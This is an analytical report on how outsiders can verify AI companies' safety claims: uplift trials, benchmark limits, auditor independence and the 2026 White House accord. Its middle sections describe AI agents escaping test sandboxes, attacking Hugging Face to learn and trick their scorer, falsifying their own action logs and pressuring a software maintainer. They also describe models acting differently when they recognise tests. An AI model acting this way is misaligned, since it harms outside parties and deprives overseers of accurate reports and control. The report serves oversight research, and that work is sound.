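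The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial in enough detail for a reader to follow most of the steps. The trial tested whether an early version of the Beam model helped novices more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Using only their assigned model, participants had five hours to write a plan for recreating a virus that could serve as a weapon. The plans had to cover 14 areas that a protocol would need to work in a laboratory.

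The threat is specific and the task is fairly close to it, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection acknowledges that the study is not statistically significant. With so few participants, neither a difference between the models nor the lack of one would be strong evidence. The comparison also measures only how much danger Beam adds beyond Kimi K3. If both models were extremely helpful, the trial would show that Beam added little danger, because the danger already existed. Reflection used the trial as one input to its judgement about releasing Beam, so a reader would want to know what the other inputs were and whether any trial result could have outweighed them.

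### Why passing a biology test proves so little

For years, companies could use benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) to argue that their models were safe. A model that did worse than biologists on biology questions was unlikely to give a novice expert-level help. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). Companies could no longer point to low scores as evidence of safety, but the high scores did not prove that the models were dangerous, because making a weapon takes more than answering questions well. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

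Harder questions can recover some of the lost information. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, but some difficult ones still do. Recent progress is concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real dangers.

An average can hide this progress. Suppose a benchmark has 20 hard questions and 80 easy ones that every recent model answers correctly. If Alder answers 5 of the hard questions correctly and Northfield's next model answers 15, the total score rises from 85 to 95 per cent. Northfield could present this as a modest gain in its safety report, although the new model answers three times as many hard questions. Readers should therefore look for separate scores on the hardest questions.

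Testers can also measure what people achieve with a model's help, which researchers call uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the tests also had scores from experts who worked without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

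The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the study may understate how much AI could help someone more practised. Uplift could also grow after a model's launch as people learn to use it, even if the model doesn't change. But the study may also overstate uplift, because participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort, and some had experience of testing language models.

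### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Solving a problem on a screen is different from doing laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other had only the internet.

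Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
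| Completion of the core tasks that the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completion of the core tasks that outside forecasters expected | 27% | 12% |

Too few people finished for the trial to have much chance of detecting a moderate effect, so the first row doesn't prove that AI is no help. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost two times in three.

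Results on the smaller steps suggest that AI helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the comparison group completed it. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it leaves open whether they had a modest one.

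How much help the participants got from the models is also uncertain. All had four hours of training in using AI, but 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn some laboratory skills best by watching. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI may help novices substantially more with analysis on a computer than with physical laboratory work.

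Some people took the trial as confirmation that a lack of hands-on skill protects the public. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' chat logs and notebooks. They focused on a task in which participants had to choose the right DNA pieces at a computer before joining them in the laboratory. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces but only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed in the laboratory.

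But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and then used them. Only 29 people began the laboratory work with the right pieces and the right method. The success rate in the laboratory may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), compared with 21 per cent on the earlier count. This is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, bad advice from the models seems to explain part of the result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

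The reanalysis was possible because the researchers had kept detailed records. If a company publishes only a completion rate, outsiders can't tell whether a failure it blamed on the participants was caused by its model.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on attackers' inexperience is a poor security strategy. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers also contributed to the reanalysis and the study of computer tasks, so these are not three independent opinions.

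### Results that arrive too late

Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Hong and colleagues published their paper six months after the trial ended, and Rodriguez and colleagues published the reanalysis nine months after that. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned launch, so trials of this kind take too long to inform the decision to release a particular model.

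Time and expertise are bigger obstacles than money. According to METR's post, whose author helped run the trial, it cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks. But it took four people more than a year, and few people know how to run such a study. The trial also covered only one threat, a novice doing standard laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be harder to run and score.

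The post suggests running large trials of several models about twice a year, and using them to check whether the quick tests still predict anything. Companies would build safeguards before a trial showed they were needed, and think in advance about which results should trigger their use. This plan only works if companies can tighten the safeguards after a launch. It would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back.

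Even after a perfect trial, someone would still have to estimate the risk from the score. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records what a future result would imply. They thought that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The estimated risk presumably rises less than novices' success because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, including a motive, materials and a way to avoid getting caught.

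The forecasters' estimates are only judgements, and they moved closer together once the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's answers. That could reflect better information or a wish not to stand out. But the exercise gives a decision-maker an advance judgement of how bad a particular result would be, which Northfield never had.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

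Companies also test how well their models behave, for example whether they answer truthfully or refuse harmful requests. A good score on such a test may reflect a model's general ability rather than safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of chat models on common safety benchmarks and on measures of general ability. Many of the safety scores rose closely in step with general ability, so a developer could improve them just by building a more capable model, and then present the improvement as progress on safety.

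Suppose existing models tend to score 0.8 points higher on a truthfulness test for each extra point on a general ability test. Northfield's next model scores 15 points higher than Alder on general ability and 13 points higher on truthfulness. The trend predicts 12 of those 13 points (15 × 0.8), leaving 1 that might reflect the safety team's work. A safety report that gave only the 13-point gain would be accurate, but it would mislead readers about how much safety work had contributed.

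Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with general capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test of something irrelevant could have one too. A high correlation isn't a flaw in a test of dangerous abilities, because scores should rise with capability if more capable models are better at helping people make weapons.

Those correlations are out of date because the models and many of the tests have changed. Later events suggest that more capable models don't automatically behave better. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1, which came after Astra, partly because the model was too deceptive. Comparing an old model with a new one still can't show what caused an improvement. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques, which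 is plausible, but Astra is also more capable. Testing two copies of Astra, one with the new training and one without, would separate the two explanations.

### Models that recognise a test

If models increasingly recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues warned, the scores on tests of behaviour could be far too reassuring.

Suppose a model recognises 80 of every 100 tests as tests and follows its rules in all 80. When it takes a situation to be real, it breaks them 10 per cent of the time. Testers would see it break the rules in only 2 of every 100 tests, because it takes just 20 of them to be real. Customers would see it break the rules 10 per cent of the time, five times as often. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the 2 per cent estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 10 per cent.

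Astra got a perfect score in OpenAI's test of whether models would attack surrounding systems. Although it solved some of the tasks honestly, a model that recognised the test as a trap would have got the same score. Britain's AI Security Institute got a less favourable result in its own simulations. The two sets of tests may have measured different things, but the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on either alone.

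A useful safety report would state how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and whether the model behaved differently in those cases. A lack of such mentions is only weak reassurance, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The report would also compare the test results with what the company's monitoring found among real users.

### How OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face

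In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. It switched off some safeguards so the scores would reflect the models' full ability, and relied on sealed-off computer environments to contain the agents. OpenAI accidentally gave some of the agents impossible tasks.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another through a shared service, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

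At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied also showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained at least one small falsification, in which the agent appeared to run one command but really ran another. These figures cover only agents that had joined the unauthorised discussion, so the rates across the whole test were probably lower. Even a lower rate matters, because evaluators commonly read such records to find out how a model got its score.

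OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that the company had several chances to notice.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the shared message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders in charge of incidents still didn't know about the board in early July |
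| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the board | The staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service, which had crashed | Staff took it offline and closed the weaknesses they knew of, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI connected the activity to an outside attack |
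| 19 and 20 July | A new alert, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Staff stopped the test and traced the break-in to OpenAI's own agents |

OpenAI therefore took 11 days to notice the July escape. It discovered that its agents had attacked another company about eight weeks after the first sighting of unauthorised internet access, and the victim had already found the attack by then. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

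OpenAI had organisational failures as well as weaknesses in its software. Different people knew different parts of what was happening, and no agreed rule required any of them to stop a test. OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of the agents that help its staff write code, so it paid less attention to research tests, where it had switched safeguards off. It also had no quick way to stop every copy of a test at once.

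Besides pausing training and extending its monitoring, OpenAI removed the shared service from its research environments and put several independent barriers between tests and the internet. Staff now receive the most severe alerts day and night and can end an experiment. The company is also writing rules on which warning signs require a response and who decides. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was judging its own system and already knew what to look for.

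### The same failure at Anthropic and a public institute

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model can therefore mistake reality for a test, as well as a test for reality. In October, after reporting further unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

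Britain's AI Security Institute, whose job is to find dangerous behaviour, also had an incident in July. During one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute had left internet access on and the hacking safeguards off. It reports that no harm resulted.

The Institute then replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, so a belief that everything was simulated can't fully explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so the apparent improvement may reflect both better behaviour and better recognition of tests.

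### Are disclosure and repair signs of function?

On 21 July, OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face break-in, a day after discovering it. By then Hugging Face had announced the attack and the two companies had compared evidence, so staying silent would have been difficult. Even a company that cared only about its reputation would probably have disclosed its part.

OpenAI's later account is better evidence. It disclosed that an internal team had seen warning signs in May and that staff had let a suspicious test continue in June, facts that outsiders would have struggled to discover. OpenAI also conceded that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response, and it let outside investigators read more than a thousand complete records. A company that was only signalling would have had good reason to omit the embarrassing dates, although it might also have feared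 that they would come out in court.

Repairs are harder to judge, because OpenAI had already made one. After the crash late on 4 July, staff found and closed the weaknesses, told the software supplier and restarted the tests on 7 July. These steps were sensible, but agents escaped again on 8 July. Staff had fixed the immediate fault without asking why the agents kept looking for a way out, or whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before.

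The changes after 20 July are more substantial because they affect who hears about a warning and who can stop a test. OpenAI also looked for causes in the models' training. Its reviewers found that serious cases of agents sharing information without permission had become much more common during one training run. But the outside investigators did not examine the planned repairs, so the public has only OpenAI's word that they address the causes. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to check, after such incidents, whether the planned repairs address the causes and whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

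The September escape was an early trial of the repairs. The alarm came within 15 minutes instead of 11 days, but the kill switch failed, so the company still could not reliably stop an escape it had detected.

The most convincing evidence that the problem has been fixed would be a log of the tests that on-call staff have stopped since July. If the new rules work, the log should include many false alarms, because the person who let the June test continue would have had to stop it before anyone knew it was dangerous.

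## Checking who verifies a company's claims

A log of stopped tests would be convincing evidence about OpenAI's repairs only if someone outside the company could read it and confirm it was complete. Outside checks can fail too, as when the independent adviser on the Nimrod signed off the safety case without reading any of the reports.

Suppose Northfield claims that its filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get Alder's help with a weapon, and an outside firm checks the claim. The firm needs access, so that it can attack the filter itself instead of relying on Northfield's summary, and the competence to attack as well as a skilled criminal would. It needs independence, so that Northfield can't replace it with a gentler firm next year, and the freedom to publish a bad result. Finally, a bad result needs a consequence, such as a delayed launch. If one of these five conditions is missing,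 the other four may achieve little, as when Northfield can ignore the result of an excellent, independent test and launch anyway.

### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The strongest evidence on auditor independence comes from an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit by a certified private firm, which measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator.

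The system looked strict. Audit teams needed qualifications in engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. The regulator could fine or close a plant that broke the limits.

But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors presumably reported measurements they had never taken. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and only skimmed most of them, so the auditors' lack of independence also weakened the consequences of the audits.

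Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
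- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

To see how much this helps someone reading an audit, suppose that 40 of every 100 readings are really above the limit, and that auditors never report a reading within the limit as above it. Under the old rules, the reader would see 60 true passes and 29 false ones, so about one pass in three would be wrong. Under the new rules, the reader would see 60 true passes and 6 false ones, so one in eleven would be wrong.

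Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from changed incentives, not just from more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, a modest difference compared with the normal variation in readings. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, improved most. By contrast, outside certification of Responsible Care had produced no detectable fall in emissions.

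Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They expect the parts to depend on one another. With higher pay alone, plants could still bribe their auditors, and with repeat visits alone, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. The penalties probably mattered too, since plants have little reason to clean up if nobody acts on a truthful report.

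AI companies are harder to check this way because two competent teams studying whether a model deceives its developers may honestly disagree, whereas two teams measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. Repeat checks would suit a misuse filter, since a second team can attack it again. For harder questions, Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A government could, for example, have someone plant a flaw in a copy of a model and see whether the reviewers notice.

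### Why auditors end up checking paperwork

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argues that these demands exceed what audits can deliver. Organisations formalise their work so that auditors can check it, and their internal control systems take on a public role. Power warns that audits can also harm organisations by imposing the values of auditing on them.

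At Northfield, this might begin with a sensible compromise. The public wants to know whether Alder could help someone make a weapon. The auditor can't determine that, so the audit covers whether Northfield has a written testing procedure, whether a manager signed it and whether the safety committee met. Northfield learns that signatures earn a clean report, and a researcher who would have tried a new kind of attack on the filter documents the standard ones instead. Northfield then does better in the next year's audit without having made the filter any stronger.

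Checking controls is often reasonable, because a financial auditor can't recheck every payment and a company with sloppy controls probably makes more mistakes. It becomes risky when nobody tests whether good controls go with good results. The repeat visits in Gujarat tested this by comparing the auditors' reports with the actual pollution.

### Did the company follow its framework, and was it worth following?

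*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of outside review. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are enough to control the danger.

Northfield would have passed a compliance review of Alder's launch, but an adequacy review would have found that no test result had a defined consequence.

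Vague promises are easier to keep and harder to check. A reviewer asked whether Northfield's safeguards were "appropriate" would have to invent a standard or admit they couldn't tell. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of such promises can become box-ticking, and suggest that reviewers list every commitment that was too unclear to assess. That list might be the most useful part of the reviewers' report for outsiders, because a company can't easily dismiss it as a difference of opinion about risk.

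Homewood and colleagues also set out three levels of ambition for a compliance review. The "Big Four" in the table are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| What do they see? | Public documents and organisation charts | Internal reports and staff interviews as well | Also codebases and monitoring systems |
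| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What happens if the company fails? | Nothing has to wait | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company could complete the minimalist review without anyone examining a model. Accountants would read the organisation chart, and the company would announce the review without delaying any launches. Such a review is independent in a weak sense and meets almost none of the other conditions. The company could still call it an "independent review" in a press release, the same term it could use for the comprehensive version.

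The evidence a reviewer sees largely determines which failures they can find. Suppose Northfield had skipped its session with the virologist. A reviewer who saw only the framework and the organisation chart would not find out. One who could read internal reports would notice that the session had no write-up, and one who could also interview staff might learn that a manager had cancelled it to protect the launch date.

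Companies have legitimate reasons to limit reviewers' access. One study cited by Homewood and colleagues found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer who has seen how a company protects its model weights could leak that information or store it carelessly. Banks and defence contractors face the same problem and deal with it by vetting reviewers, keeping sensitive files in a secure room and recording which files each reviewer opens. A company can also give the full findings to its board and a government while publishing only a summary, though outsiders then need some assurance that the summary is fair.

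### Which companies have agreed to reviews

In 2025, Homewood and colleagues identified two companies, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, that had committed to compliance reviews of their frameworks. OpenAI had made a narrower commitment to outside audits of its security controls. Anthropic also held an outside certificate under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security.

The best-known outside reviews of 2026 examined particular claims or systems. METR assessed sections of Anthropic's Risk Reports, under terms that let Anthropic limit what METR published. METR's test of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to cover more of its work. These reviews involved far more technical access than the minimalist model, but none checked whether a company had followed its whole framework.

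The companies also agreed to give METR access, and could decline next time. A paid reviewer is under more pressure to please the company. Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors want to keep large clients, and that a small firm may depend on one client for much of its income. A firm that also sells the company consulting or model evaluations has even more to lose. Since only about a dozen companies have frameworks, a reviewer known for being strict could quickly run out of customers.

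Auditors can also benefit from a reputation for honesty, because companies often want an auditor whom others respect. In Gujarat this wasn't enough to keep auditors honest, since plants mainly wanted a cheap report showing compliance. Reputation probably works better where investors or customers can eventually discover that an audit was wrong, but outsiders may never learn that a reviewer was too lenient about a rare catastrophic risk.

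### The proposals of autumn 2026

The escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 increased interest in outside checks, although one proposal was already under discussion. In a July essay, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

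Amodei proposed that companies give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify that the companies keep their safety commitments. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the agreement's title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. It is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

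*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement's four layers. Companies should have internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

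The table compares the three main ideas with the five conditions, as far as their supporters have specified them.

| Condition | Industry standards body | Employee-like access | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | To models before release | Yes, the broadest of the three | Not specified |
| Competence | Likely, if it can recruit | Depends on who gets the access | No required qualifications |
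| Independence | Partial, if the industry runs it | Depends on who chooses and pays | Required but not defined |
| Freedom to publish | Not settled | Not settled | Not required |
| Consequence | Only if it can punish members or block a release | None on its own | Repairs overseen by the company's own board |

A standards body would stop a company from shopping for a lenient tester, because every member would face the same one. But the companies might design and fund the body together, and could agree on tests they all expect to pass. A voluntary body would also lack FINRA's legal backing, so an AI developer could leave after failing a test. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a federal regulator.

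Elon Musk proposed that rival companies, including several in China, test one another's models. Rivals have the necessary skill and a strong incentive to find faults, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate them. America's nuclear operators made mutual inspection work, but they competed less fiercely for customers than AI companies do and kept fewer trade secrets from one another.

Employee-like access would let evaluators see things a company might not think to show a visitor. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in June might have heard about the security alert and asked why the test was continuing. But evaluators who work with a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Rotating the evaluators and paying them from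 a common fund would reduce that risk. Amodei's proposal is also mainly about compliance. Even with perfect access, evaluators would need to be able to judge whether the commitments themselves were strong enough.

The FRONTIER Act would make embedded evaluators compulsory, so a company could no longer withdraw its invitation after an unwelcome report. This would make the evaluators much more independent, provided the company didn't also choose them.

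The Joint Commitment covers the most companies but gives the least detail. Three of its four layers check or oversee another layer, the arrangement that worried Power. These layers could still be useful if the outside auditor tries to break a model's safeguards. But if the auditor only reads the internal team's report, and the board only reads the auditor's, all three groups could approve a control that nobody has tested.

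Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the agreement doesn't define who is qualified to be an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but evidence from Gujarat supports the criticism. Even Gujarat's old system had certified auditors, a limit on consecutive years and a penalty for false reports, and almost a third of audits were still wrong.

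On 3 December the White House published deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. No deadline applies to the auditors' work.

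The deadline for hiring auditors falls awkwardly, a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor hired early could push for testable standards. But Desai warns that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not judge them objectively, so the company would need a different auditor.

Nobody can enforce these commitments. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the agreement as a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

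On 1 January, anyone will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name, which is more than most voluntary promises allow. An auditor hired for show may still take the job seriously, as some American equal-employment officers did. Much will depend on whether the companies then disclose what the auditor examined, what it wasn't allowed to see, who else pays it and what they changed as a result.

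Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. Bogen said outside testing also needs measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about a failed check, a requirement that companies fix the problems, and a clear division of responsibilities.

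### Employees who report problems

A company's own staff have better access than any auditor and usually know the models better. They are also the least independent, because the company pays them and many would profit from a successful launch. Homewood and colleagues note that employees might also withhold information from a reviewer because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. One experiment they cite found that people in groups may behave dishonestly when they share the reward.

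Some research suggests that employees tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. Reviewers can encourage this by interviewing employees privately and protecting their identities, and the company can confirm in writing that its confidentiality agreements don't apply to those conversations.

Information can also come out through the press. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the White House meeting, partly from company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in at Hugging Face. If that account is right, people inside OpenAI knew what an outside reviewer would have needed to know, but they had no way to make the company act on it, and the public learned of their warnings only after the break-in.

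California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. A company can set up such a channel quickly. A reviewer could check whether it works by asking how many reports it has received, how long people waited for an answer, and whether any report delayed a launch. If there have been no reports, staff may have no concerns or may not trust the channel. The reviewer could also have someone submit a realistic invented report and see who responds.

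### Too few people to do the checking

Even if companies accepted all five conditions, they might struggle to find reviewers. Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm on the skills and standing that a compliance review needs.

| Type of firm | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accountants | Low | High | High | High | High |
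| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

No type of firm scores high on everything. Only the evaluation firms, such as METR and Apollo Research, score high on AI expertise, but they are small and have no experience of compliance reviews. The paper's ratings are subjective, and one of its authors works for METR, but the general pattern is plausible.

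The shortage also makes the Gujarat remedy hard to copy. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked at the plants in each year of the experiment, and a separate group of colleges checked their readings. If only three organisations can evaluate an advanced AI model, assigning them at random achieves little, because each would soon be assigned to the same company again. There might also be no other organisation left to check their work.

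The Joint Commitment requires six of the world's largest AI developers to hire from this small pool by the same date. This could lead to premature load bearing, in which verification firms accept work they can't yet do and sign reports they don't fully understand.

One answer is to divide the work, because much of a compliance review needs little knowledge of AI. An accountant with the right files could establish that Northfield never wrote down what score would count as significant help, or that managers fixed the launch date before the tests began. An evaluation firm could then concentrate on attacking the filter. Homewood and colleagues suggest such partnerships, but warn that they can blur responsibility. The Nimrod's safety case, which involved three organisations, shows how serious the consequences can be, so one reviewer should be answerable for the overall conclusion.

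Better pay for reviewers would also help. When the Gujarat scheme paid enough to cover a proper audit, more firms applied than it could use. Those firms already had the necessary skills, whereas AI reviewers would need time to acquire them, and few people will train for a job that hardly anyone pays for. Accountants have begun to respond, and Desai describes a joint service from their American professional body and AIUC that combines a conventional audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The service may produce people who can check ordinary business products long before it produces anyone who can judge whether a frontier model is deceiving its developer.

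## Checking regulators and state institutes

An auditor can report that a company's misuse filter doesn't work, but usually only a public body can make the company fix it or take the model off sale. The factories in Gujarat had a reason to respond to honest audits because a regulator could fine them or close them.

Public bodies can also have form without function. A government can announce an AI office, appoint its head and publish its mandate within months, long before anyone there can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

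### What happens if a company refuses

Suppose a government body asks to test Northfield's model Alder before its launch, and Northfield says no.

What a regulator or state institute can do depends first on the law, because some can fine Northfield or block Alder and others can only complain. Even a body with strong powers needs technical staff who can attack a filter or read a training log, and a budget for their pay and computing power. It needs access to Alder early enough for the results to affect the launch, and enough independence from its own ministers and from Northfield to act on an unwelcome result. The best evidence that a body has all of this is a case in which it used its powers and a company then changed what it was doing.

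Independence is the hardest of these to judge. In 2002 the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi published an index that measures it using the laws that govern an agency. It has five groups of questions: the head of the agency, its board, its relationship with government and parliament, its finances and internal organisation, and its powers. Each answer scores between 0 and 1. For example, a fixed term of more than eight years for the agency's head scores 1, a five-year term scores 0.6, and no fixed term scores 0. The agency's overall score is the average of the five group scores.

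An average score can hide a critical weakness. One regulator might score 0.6 in every group, while another scores 0.9 for its head, 0.9 for its board, 0.7 for its relationship with government, 0.5 for its powers and 0 for finances and organisation. Both average 0.6, but a ministry controls the second regulator's money and hires its staff, so a displeased minister could leave it without staff.

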